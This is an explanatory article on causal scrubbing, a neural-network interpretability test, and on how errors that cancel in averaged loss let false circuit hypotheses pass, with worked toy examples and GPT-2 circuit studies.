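# How canceling errors let false interpretability hypotheses pass causal scrubbing

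## How causal scrubbing tests and scores a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing claims about how a neural network computes its answers. The experimenter states which internal parts of the network matter for some behavior and what each part represents. A program then scrambles everything that could be scrambled without harm if the claim were true, and measures whether the network still performs as well on average. Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and five colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (December 2022). The method catches many false claims but not all. Some of the scrambling may help the network while some hurts it, and if the two effects offset each other, average performance barely changes.

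Causal scrubbing is a method from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, step by step, what a trained network does. Researchers often draw a network as a computational graph, in which each node is a computation and each edge carries the result of one computation into another. A node's activation is the value it computes on a given input. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that a researcher claims carries out one behavior, such as completing a repeated name.

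Before causal scrubbing, each team generally checked its circuits with experiments chosen for the case. One group, which believed it had located stored facts in the language model GPT-2, replaced the activations of the relevant neurons and observed that the model behaved as though the edited fact were true. Another offered six lines of evidence for a single claim. Redwood Research argued that to judge such work, a reader had to understand both the behavior and the proposed explanation in depth and then rely on judgment, which would not scale to larger models or teams. It wanted something closer to automated software testing, where the checks follow mechanically from a precise statement of what the program should do.

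### The formal hypothesis

Formally, a hypothesis is a triple, (G, I, c). G is the model's computational graph, usually with the loss (a penalty for wrong answers) computed as the last step. The experimenter may redraw G, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as its output stays the same on every input in the dataset. I, the interpretation, is a human-readable graph whose nodes compute simple features of the input. The correspondence c maps each node of I to its own node of G, and every edge in I must have a matching edge in G. Under the hypothesis, any node of G that c leaves out is unimportant for the behavior.

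In the writeup's running example, a model reads three numbers and predicts a True or False label. Three nodes, A, B and C, each receive the numbers and pass their results to a fourth node, D, which determines the prediction. According to the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, B whether the second does, and D whether at least one of them does. Under the hypothesis, the third number and node C do not matter. This rule can disagree with the label on some inputs, and the hypothesis implies that the model gets those inputs wrong.

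The correspondence specifies only which nodes match, not what activation in A stands for "True". Causal scrubbing therefore tests the claim that inputs which agree on the feature are interchangeable as far as A is concerned, which is weaker than the hypothesis seems to be. Labeling A "the first number is 3 or less" would permit the same swaps and give the same score.

### The permitted replacements

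The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label True, and the first number exceeds 3 in each. If the hypothesis is right, the experimenter can therefore run the model on (5, 6, 7) using A's activation from (8, 0, 4), and the output should be about as good as before. The same is true of D, because at least one condition holds for each input, but not of B, because the second number exceeds 3 only in (5, 6, 7).

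The method also replaces what the hypothesis calls unimportant. It can take C's activation from any input in the dataset. It can do the same for the second and third numbers that go into A, and for the first and third that go into B. To make this possible, the method treats the graph as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input, so A and B can receive different sets of numbers.

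Replacing an activation with the value the same node takes on another input from the dataset is called resampling ablation. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis allows:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its label will score this run.
2. Start at the output node and look at each node that feeds into it.
3. If the interpretation includes the feeding node, draw a new input at random from all those that agree with the current one on that node's feature. Then treat the feeding node in the same way, with the new input as the current one.
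4. If the interpretation leaves the feeding node out, take its activation from a randomly drawn input. All the left-out nodes that feed the same node share one such draw.
5. On reaching the input, return its value, and compute each node from the values collected below it until the output is ready.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the loss.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). For D, the algorithm needs an input on which at least one condition holds, and it might draw (8, 0, 4). It then needs an input for A whose first number exceeds 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and one for B whose second number is at most 3, such as (7, 2, 8). It keeps the 9 for A and fills the other two places from a random input, so A might receive (9, 7, 5). In the same way, it keeps the 2 for B, which might receive (4, 2, 1). C might run on (1, 1, 6). None of these numbers was taken from the reference input.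 If the hypothesis is correct, D should still produce an activation that stands for True. The result is scored against the label True.

The network run in this way is the scrubbed model, and its average loss is the scrubbed loss. Ordinary ablation experiments disturb only the parts outside a proposed circuit. Causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes in a formal restatement of the method. This lets it test claims about what a part represents as well as which parts matter. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

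The sharing rule in step 4 keeps the score from depending on how the experimenter happened to draw the graph. Without it, a layer drawn as one node would get a single random input, while the same layer drawn as eight nodes would get eight. Under the rule, unimportant activations that feed the same node come from the same input, so they keep their normal relationship to one another, while those that feed different nodes come from separately sampled inputs and lose it. Redwood Research considered other choices reasonable too, each amounting to a slightly different hypothesis. Sampling more of the inputs separately makes a hypothesis more specific because it permits more swaps.

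The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that, under this random drawing, the values arriving at each node of the interpretation have the same joint distribution as in a normal run on a single input. Subject to that constraint, the copies of the input are as random as possible (they have maximum entropy). The scrubbed model therefore keeps the relationships specified in the hypothesis and loses as many others as possible.

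### Why the authors resample

A simpler way to test whether a module matters is to set its activation to zero, or to its average over the dataset. Redwood Research objected that these interventions test the wrong claim. Researchers who call a module unimportant usually mean that the task doesn't require any information its output carries about the particular input. They rarely mean that the network ignores the output altogether, which would imply that even enormous numbers could replace it without harm. Later parts of the network may still depend on the output having its typical size and spread. An activation taken from a random input keeps that size and spread but loses the information about the original input.

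Setting a module's output to zero or to its average can also mislead. Suppose a model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and learned to use module M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero makes the model use M3 instead, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks irrelevant even though the model normally relies on it. Resampling gives the model a plausible but wrong value from M2, so performance drops as it should. Or suppose a model happens to give larger answers when some irrelevant module is set to its average. Averaging that module improves the score on data where the model usually guesses too low and worsens it on data where the model guesses too high.

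*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for disabled parts, called resampling "probably the most principled" of four options because every replacement is a value the network really produces. It also noted that mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resampling inserts many different activations and averages their effects. Researchers have continued to use different methods. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) described resampling as a commonly used alternative, while *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reported that researchers usually remove components by zero or mean ablation.

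### The score

A raw loss is hard to interpret, so the authors place it on a scale between two reference points. One is the loss of the original model. The other is the randomized loss, which they obtain by shuffling the model's outputs across inputs so that the answers no longer have anything to do with the questions. The result is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 100% × (randomized loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomized loss − original loss)

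If the original loss is 0.20, the randomized loss 1.00 and the scrubbed loss 0.36, the hypothesis recovers (1.00 − 0.36) / (1.00 − 0.20), or 80%, of the loss. The randomized loss is higher than the loss from predicting the base rates for every input, because the shuffled model still assigns high probabilities to its answers.

The score can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. If scrubbing lowers the loss in the example to 0.12, the score is 110%, and if the scrubbed model does worse than the shuffled one, the score is negative. Each loss in the formula is an average over the whole dataset. The authors chose to average so that an explanation would not have to account for random noise in the model's answers. The score therefore compares the average loss before and after scrubbing, and does not measure how the loss changed on any single input.

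A hypothesis that claims little can also get a high score easily. If it treats everything in the network as important, causal scrubbing allows no swap that could change anything, so the scrubbed model performs just like the original and the hypothesis recovers 100%. A score can therefore be interpreted only alongside the number and severity of the replacements that produced it.

### An example from a language model

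Work on induction heads shows the method in normal use. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. For example, if a passage has already mentioned "Dursley", a model that has just read "Mrs. Durs" can complete the name this way.

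An induction head forms a query at the current position, which describes what to look for, and keys at earlier positions, which describe what is there. When a key matches the query, the head copies the corresponding value. The standard account at the time was that queries and values come directly from the tokens, while keys come from a head in the previous layer that looks one token back. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a test of this account on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, using text that ended in tokens for which induction often helps.

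For this experiment, the team set the zero point of the scale by feeding the induction heads an unrelated sequence rather than by shuffling the model's outputs. The unrelated sequence raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the percentages are the share of that 0.053 increase that each hypothesis recovered. Tested one at a time, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, they recovered only 35%, for a loss of about 0.194.

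The team then revised the hypothesis. Letting the induction heads use the typical behavior of all the first-layer heads brought the figure to 62%. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, so that the heads could match longer phrases, brought it to 76%. Leaving the inputs from four first-layer heads to the queries and keys unscrubbed raised it to 91%, but the team thought this version explained too little about what those heads do. Their final hypothesis was that three of the heads act as though they attend only to the current token when queries are formed. It scored 86%, but they preferred it to the 91% version because it was more specific and was tested with more swaps.

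### From a prediction to a verdict

The low score showed that the simple account was wrong or incomplete, since the swaps would have left performance roughly unchanged if it had been true and complete. A high score is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than a low score is against it. A true hypothesis predicts preserved performance, but other things can preserve performance too, and Redwood Research said in the original writeup that it could not guarantee that a hypothesis that passes is a good one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests. The strictest, full causal abstraction, also covers swaps that should change the output, and requires the output to change as the hypothesis predicts.

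One of the writeup's authors later regretted calling the method a test. In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, which evaluates the method on small artificial graphs, this author suggested describing it more modestly as a way to derive one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which the researcher can then compare with what the model does. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem. If it holds, the swaps may have changed nothing that matters, as the hypothesis implies, or they may have changed several things that matter, with effects that cancel in the average.

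## Ignored correlations that make a wrong hypothesis score better

Causal scrubbing destroys every correlation that a hypothesis leaves out. Some of these correlations make the network perform worse, so destroying them raises the hypothesis's score. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the original writeup by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes cases in which the method does not detect that a hypothesis is "importantly false or incomplete". In each case, the hypothesis neglects a correlation that hurts the model, and the resulting gain can offset the loss from neglecting another correlation that helps it.

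The authors considered most of these cases pathological. They thought a researcher working in good faith would never propose such hypotheses, and a reviewer would easily spot them. They studied the cases partly because they had sometimes been unsure which of two reasonable hypotheses to prefer, and an exaggerated version made the wrong choice easier to see. They also hoped that untrusted researchers or automated systems could one day search for hypotheses, which would require a check that does not depend on the searcher's good faith.

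### Leaving out a circuit that inhibits

A network may learn a rule of thumb that works often but not always, along with other circuits that inhibit it. On inputs where the rule gives the right answer, these circuits only hurt performance. If a hypothesis about those inputs omits the inhibiting circuits, scrubbing replaces their activations with ones from unrelated inputs, and they stop suppressing the right answer.

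GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, contains heads of this kind. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name mover" heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, counted from zero), also attend to names but lower the score of the name they attend to. The team speculated that these heads help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

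In an example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the right token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. An inhibiting head subtracts 3 and other components add 3, so the total is still 10. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head also gives 10, so it seems to explain everything, although it omits a contribution of 3 in each direction. If the researcher then adds the other helpful components but not the inhibiting head, the hypothesis covers more of the model but gives a less accurate logit of 13.

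In a reply to a comment on Redwood Research's appendix, one author described a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A hypothesis with a single sin(x) component gives the right output for every x but misses two of the three components. Comparing the outputs of the original and scrubbed models on each input would not reveal the omission.

Wang and colleagues found a similar result for the GPT-2 circuit using a different test. They measured how far the logit of the right name exceeded that of the other name, which averaged 3.56 for the full model. They then kept only a proposed circuit and set every other head to its average activation. With their full circuit of 26 heads, the average differed from the full model's by 0.46. With a simpler circuit, which left out the negative heads and the backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, it differed by only 0.1. A less complete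 account can therefore match average performance more closely, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving out the negative heads because the backup heads were missing too.

The team tested the simpler circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the full model. The full model then did much better than the circuit, which showed that the circuit was missing parts the model could use. Even the 26-head circuit failed a harder version of this check, in which the team searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove. The gap between circuit and model reached 3.09.

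Chan and colleagues did not expect the inhibition problem to occur often, because the helpful and harmful effects that a hypothesis omits have to be equal in size. They noted that this could happen without much luck if a researcher kept adding helpful components to a hypothesis until the score looked right, and then stopped. They also did not expect the problem when a researcher measures loss on the model's training data, since training generally would not leave a model with components that only make it worse.

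Later work on head 10.7 supports this second expectation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined the head on a replica of GPT-2's training data. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This reduces the model's loss over the whole training distribution. The head looks harmful in indirect object identification because the repeated word is the right answer in that task. But researchers often study circuits on narrow tasks like this one, where the authors' reassurance does not apply.

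The effects of such heads are also hard to measure separately and then add. If an experimenter disables the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so performance falls by less than the name movers contributed. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the model's compensation for the lost name movers to the two negative heads. The fixed values of +10 and −3 in the induction example therefore simplify what happens in a real network.

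### Drawing noise in separate pieces

The second case comes from a toy model in which one neuron has to handle two features. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is ax₁² + bx₂². The model computes (cx₁ + dx₂)² + e, where a and b belong to the task and training chooses c, d and e. The loss is the squared difference between the target and the model's answer. Multiplied out, the answer is:

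c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂ + e

The first two terms track the target. The third is interference, an error that arises because the features share a neuron. A reasonable hypothesis is that the first two terms matter and the interference is noise. Scrubbing then replaces the interference with its value on a random input. The errors fall on different inputs but have the same average size, so the loss stays about the same and the hypothesis recovers roughly 100% of the loss. Redwood Research regarded this as the correct result, because the model performs about as well with random interference.

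Suppose that cd = 0.5. The interference is then x₁x₂, which has variance 1 and adds 1 to the average loss. An experimenter who redraws the graph may write the interference as two equal halves, 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂. Each half has variance 0.25. In the original model the halves are always equal, so the variance of their sum is:

0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 1

The last term comes from the correlation between the halves. If scrubbing draws each half from a different input, this term disappears and the variance falls to 0.5, because the halves now partly cancel instead of always reinforcing each other. The loss also falls by 0.5, although the hypothesis explains nothing new.

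The sharing rule for left-out nodes normally prevents this by drawing both halves from the same input. The experimenter can get around the rule by giving each half its own node in the interpretation and assigning each node a feature that has the same value on every input. Any input then qualifies as a replacement for either half, so the algorithm draws one separately for each.

Suppose the interference is the model's only error, so the original loss is 1, and suppose the randomized loss is 3. Splitting the noise lowers the scrubbed loss to 0.5, so the loss recovered is (3 − 0.5) / (3 − 1), or 125%. If the hypothesis also omits a useful component whose removal raises the loss by 0.5, the scrubbed loss returns to 1 and the loss recovered is 100%. Splitting the noise into more pieces can hide a larger omission. Ten equal pieces drawn separately have a total variance of 0.1, which is low enough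 to hide an omission that adds 0.9 to the loss.

Ignoring a correlation can also lower a hypothesis's score. If another part of the model corrected for the interference, scrubbing would separate the error from its correction and the loss would rise. The hypothesis would then have to include the correction to recover the full loss.

### Getting the answer from the hypothesis

In the third case, false information in the hypothesis itself improves the scrubbed model. Redwood Research imagined a game in which a model receives a number and a mode, which is EASY or HARD equally often. The model has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled code computed from the number. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know".

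| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A model that cannot compute hashes is right half the time when it guesses. In EASY mode, guessing averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 points. In HARD mode, guessing averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 points, so the model does better by answering "I don't know" and scoring 0. The best strategy averages (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 points across both modes.

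Under another hypothesis, also false, the model guesses in EASY mode but gives the correct answer in HARD mode. The interpretation has a single node between input and score, which represents the model's answer. Scrubbing therefore replaces each input with a random one for which the hypothesis predicts the same answer, runs the model on the replacement, and scores the result against the reference input.

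Suppose the reference input is HARD and its correct answer is 1. Half the time, the replacement is another HARD input whose correct answer is 1, so the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half of the time, the replacement is an EASY input on which the model guesses 1, which is correct for the reference input and earns 10 points. The average score for HARD inputs is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

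Suppose instead that the reference input is EASY and the model would guess 1. Half the time the replacement is HARD, and the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Otherwise the replacement is an EASY input on which the model also guesses 1. This guess is right for the reference input half the time, so it scores 0.5 on average. The average for EASY inputs is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, down from 0.5.

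The scrubbed model averages (5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625 points across both modes, more than ten times the original's 0.25. The model still cannot compute a hash, but the experimenter's program uses the correct answers to find matching inputs, which passes those answers to the scrubbed model.

Shuffling the model's outputs across inputs would give an average of −1.125 points, so on the usual scale the hypothesis recovers (2.625 + 1.125) / (0.25 + 1.125), or about 273%. A researcher would notice a score that high, since a true hypothesis should recover about 100%. But a hypothesis that gained from ignoring correlations on fewer inputs, and also left out something useful, could score near 100%.

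### The parenthesis checker

The causal scrubbing researchers met a milder version of the problem in their own experiments. They had trained a small transformer, with three layers and two attention heads per layer, to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. Every position can attend in both directions. The training set contained 100,000 labeled strings, some designed to be difficult. The researchers used only the randomly generated strings for causal scrubbing. About 26% of these were balanced, and the model classified 99.99% of them correctly.

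A string of parentheses is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of open and close parentheses. The horizon test requires that, from every position to the end of the string, there are no more open parentheses than close ones. Earlier work had suggested that head 0.0 computes the proportion of open parentheses from each position to the end. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 seemed to pass on the result of the count test, and head 2.1 seemed to pass on the result of the horizon test.

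Chan and colleagues ran each experiment on 2,000 scrubbed inputs:

| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| 0b | Outputs shuffled across inputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an open parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
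| 2a | As 1b, and 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | As 2a, with a formula for head 0.0's output | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | As 1b, and head 2.1 uses a separate horizon test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, with a more accurate account of the proportion that head 0.0 computes | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c | As 3a, with the input at each position split into four separately drawn parts | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
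| 3d | As 3a, with the input at each position split into two separately drawn parts | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Some of these results show that a hypothesis can score high even when it is incomplete or when one of its claims barely affects the score. Experiment 1a recovered 88% even though it left out the check on the first parenthesis, and the team noted that the score did not indicate that anything was missing. In a control for experiment 2a, replacing head 0.0's output on the paths to heads 1.0 and 2.0 with its output on a random input still recovered 84%, so only about 4 percentage points depended on the claim about head 0.0.

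Experiments 3a, 3c and 3d concern the input to head 2.1, which is a sum of terms from the embedding (the initial encoding of the string) and earlier layers. In 3a, scrubbing replaced the whole sum at each position with the sum from a separately drawn string that gave the same result on the horizon test there. Some unbalanced strings pass the test at a position, but their sum there still indicates that they are unbalanced. One such sum was enough to make head 2.1 treat the whole string as unbalanced, and with up to 40 separate draws the scrubbed model usually received at least one. Its loss on balanced strings was 3.61.

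Experiment 3d split each sum in two. The terms that the hypothesis treated as important came from a string with the same test result, and the other terms came from a random string. Experiment 3c also drew each of the three important terms from its own string. Both hypotheses are more specific than 3a and permit more swaps, so they should have been harder to satisfy. But the loss recovered rose from 77% in 3a to 81% in 3d and 84% in 3c. The improvement is about two standard errors in 3d and more than three in 3c, so chance is an unlikely explanation, particularly for 3c.

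The authors concluded that the gains were not legitimate. As in the noise example, drawing the terms separately diluted a harmful signal that the model normally receives in full. If a hypothesis allows the terms to come from different strings, it also allows them to come from the same one. Drawing them together turns 3c and 3d back into 3a, which scored 77%. The authors proposed letting an adversary ask for terms to be drawn together whenever the hypothesis allows it. Experiment 3b also reached 84%, but by describing head 0.0 more accurately, so the score alone isn't enough to tell a better explanation from a diluted error.

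The percentages also look less impressive beside a simple baseline. A model that ignores its input and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74), or 0.573, which would count as recovering about 87% on the team's scale. Experiments 3a to 3d and experiment 4 all had higher losses than this baseline. The team later acknowledged that it should have included the comparison, but still considered the explanations meaningful. The scrubbed models remain very confident, so their mistakes add a lot to the loss, and adjusting that confidence should lower it considerably. Their accuracy supports this defense, since it was between 82% and 88% in those five experiments, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. A few months after publication, one author commented on Redwood Research's writeup that it had been a mistake to think they knew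 what "loss explained" meant.

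## Gains on some inputs that hide losses on others

In the hash game, scrubbing raised the model's score on HARD inputs and lowered it on EASY ones. Such gains and losses can balance, which Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and three coauthors called "cancellation" and presented as the main finding of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (March 2023).

The team built small computational graphs by hand, so they knew each one's correct interpretation. They began with a control in which the score worked as intended. The graph adds four digits from 0 to 9 in a fixed order, ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and never makes a mistake. The team wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits, and scrubbed the graph 10,000 times under each. The correct order gave a mean squared error of 0. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, since x₁ + x₀ equals x₀ + x₁. Other orders gave losses that grew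 as the hypothesis misdescribed more of the computation. Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.

The team also described a milder limitation. One graph tests whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ for digits from 1 to 9, while the hypothesis is that it tests whether x₀ > x₁. The scrubbed loss is 0 because the two tests agree on every input. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two ways of computing the same node, but a researcher can split the node into steps and test those. Cancellation is more serious because it lets through hypotheses that predict the wrong output on particular inputs.

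### Two false hypotheses that pass

The first example has four equally common inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The correct label is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first bit, but the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit of the reference input and draws the first at random, so the model's answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

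| Input | Label | Model's answer | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average loss is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing. The team counted this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the shuffled model's loss is also 0.5, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

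The second example uses a model that does better than chance. Each input consists of three digits from 0 to 9 and a final number that is either −1 or 1. The label is the sum of all four. The model computes the sum but adds 2, so its absolute error is 2 on every input. According to the false hypothesis, the model ignores the final number. Scrubbing replaces that number with a random one, which leads to four equally likely cases:

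| Final number in reference input | Final number after scrubbing | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error after scrubbing is (2 + 0 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 2, the same as before. Shuffling gives an error of 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss.

Squared error would reveal the problem, but only slightly. It rises from 4 to (4 + 0 + 16 + 4) / 4 = 6, but the shuffled model's squared error is about 55.5, so the hypothesis would still recover (55.5 − 6) / (55.5 − 4), or 96%.

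### Why the model's own mistakes matter

Absolute error cannot fall below zero, so if a model is right on every input, scrubbing can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. Without the offset of 2, the errors in the four cases above would be 0, 2, 2 and 0, and scrubbing would raise the average from 0 to 1. With the offset, a swap that lowers the answer by 2 corrects the model's mistake, and this gain cancels the error added by a swap that raises the answer by 2.

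If a loss cannot be negative, the gains from scrubbing cannot add up to more than the original loss, which limits how much harm they can hide. The parenthesis checker's original loss was 0.0003, so gains over the original model could offset almost nothing. In the induction experiment, the original loss was 0.160, about three times the 0.053 difference between 0% and 100% on the scale. That left far more room for cancellation, but we cannot tell from the averages whether any occurred.

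*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* therefore advises caution with models that generalize poorly. The team did not estimate how often cancellation happens in trained networks.

### Comparing each input before averaging

One commenter on the post, apparently an author of the 2022 writeup, had been about to reply that the original already described this effect, and was astonished to find that it did not. The same comment proposed a remedy. Let L be the loss on one input before scrubbing and Lₛ the loss after. Causal scrubbing normally compares the average of L with the average of Lₛ. The commenter suggested measuring the size of the change on each input first and then averaging:

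|E[L] − E[Lₛ]| ≤ E|L − Lₛ|

E is the average. The left side is the usual comparison, in which increases and decreases can offset each other. The right side counts increases and decreases alike as changes, so it is always at least as large. In the XOR example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.5, because the error changes by 1 in half of the runs. In the sum example, the left side is 0 and the right side is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1. Any hypothesis that leaves the right side at zero also passes the usual comparison, but a hypothesis can pass the usual comparison when the right side is above zero.

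Researchers have to calculate the difference in loss separately for each run. Suppose that, for one input, half of the permitted replacements raise the loss by 1 and half lower it by 1. A researcher who first averages the scrubbed loss for that input will see no change.

The loss can stay the same on every run even when the model's answers change. For example, a guess that is 2 too high has the same absolute error as one that is 2 too low. Another commenter therefore proposed comparing the outputs of the original and scrubbed models directly. For models that output probabilities, researchers could use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For other models, they could keep the original loss function and use the original model's answers as the labels.

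Scheurer's team thought that averaging a KL divergence could still allow cancellation. The commenter disagreed, and was right about outputs, because the divergence is never negative and so a difference on one input cannot offset a difference on another. Causal abstraction methods already compare outputs in a way that prevents this cancellation. Their usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of individual swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same answer.

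The team recommended checking the loss recovered on individual inputs, and reported that researchers at Redwood had started examining individual losses. It also acknowledged that people use averages because a single number is convenient when repeatedly revising and retesting a hypothesis.

### The dispute over noise

Redwood Research chose to compare averages so that a hypothesis would not have to explain noise. If the full distributions of results were compared, a hypothesis would have to explain even a randomly initialized network, which does nothing interesting. A per-input comparison would also reject the correct hypothesis about the neuron that handles two features, because scrubbing moves the neuron's interference to different inputs.

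A commenter on the 2023 post added that researchers often want to explain one particular number. They may ask why a model does well on a validation set, hoping to predict whether it will do well on other data. On this view, a test should require an explanation of only that number.

A reader of Redwood's appendix objected with an example. Suppose a model computes sin(x), and a researcher scores it on unusual data where the right answer is always 0. If the scrubbed model computes cos(x), its mean squared error over a full cycle is the same, even though its outputs are very different. One of the appendix's authors replied that squared error against 0 only measures how badly the model does on this data, and that a researcher who wants to explain why the model tracks sin(x) should measure distance from sin(x) instead. The reader answered that, with a real network, the researcher doesn't know in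 advance which function the model computes.

A critic in the 2023 discussion questioned whether researchers can safely dismiss such differences as noise. Suppose that, under a hypothesis, only an activation's sign matters. Doubling the activation should then leave every output unchanged. If the outputs change but the average loss does not, the hypothesis is wrong, because the activation's size affects the computation. On new data, a rule that barely helped on the test data could be crucial, and leftover memorized answers that did no harm could ruin performance. The critic expected this to be fairly common, since a narrow dataset rarely needs all the special cases that a network has learned to check for.

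The XOR example supports the critic. The model is always right on inputs that end in 0 and always wrong on inputs that end in 1. Under the false hypothesis, it would be right half the time on each group. If the new data contained only inputs ending in 1, the hypothesis would predict a loss of 0.5, but the actual loss would be 1. The average would therefore fail to predict performance on other data, which was its defender's reason for using it.

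Redwood's objection still applies when the differences are random. A large per-input change with a stable average is therefore a reason to examine the affected inputs, but it does not prove the hypothesis false. The author who replied about sin(x) similarly advised that a circuit that does well on one metric and badly on all the others has probably been overfitted to that metric.

### Errors that cancel on every input

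Per-input comparison has a limit of its own, as the earlier example f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) makes clear. If a hypothesis includes only the first term, the other two feed the same addition, so under the sharing rule they receive the same random input, x′. The scrubbed model computes:

sin(x) + sin(x′) − sin(x′) = sin(x)

Both sides of the inequality are therefore 0, whatever the value of x′, and so is any measure of the distance between outputs.

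Drawing the two omitted terms from different inputs would reveal them. The scrubbed model would then compute sin(x) + sin(x′) − sin(x″), and the mean squared difference between its output and the original model's would be 1 if the inputs were spread evenly over a full cycle. But this is a different experiment, and the researcher would need a reason to run it. The example's author expected fewer false hypotheses to pass when comparing outputs instead of losses, but expected some to pass anyway.

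### How later circuit scores handle individual inputs

Averages can also hide failures in circuit tests that are simpler than full causal scrubbing. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reexamined the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for indirect object identification. They disabled everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names remained.

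The original test gave a score of 87%. Disabling individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Replacing activations with ones from other prompts generally gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Disabling parts at every token position also gave lower scores than sparing the positions named in the circuit.

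The order of averaging also mattered. Suppose the full model's logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Neither summary shows that the circuit is wrong on both prompts. On the real data, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended evaluating the worst case as well.

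Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argued that this variation is largely benign. Even when they found a separate circuit for each input, a few inputs scored extremely badly. The full model usually showed almost none of the behavior on these inputs, so calculating the score meant dividing by a number close to zero. The gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller on such inputs. This explains the most extreme percentages well, but a matching average is still not evidence that a circuit works on each prompt. This problem with division also suggests refining Scheurer's advice, because a percentage calculated for each input can become very large for the same reason, whereas the difference |L − Lₛ| involves no division.

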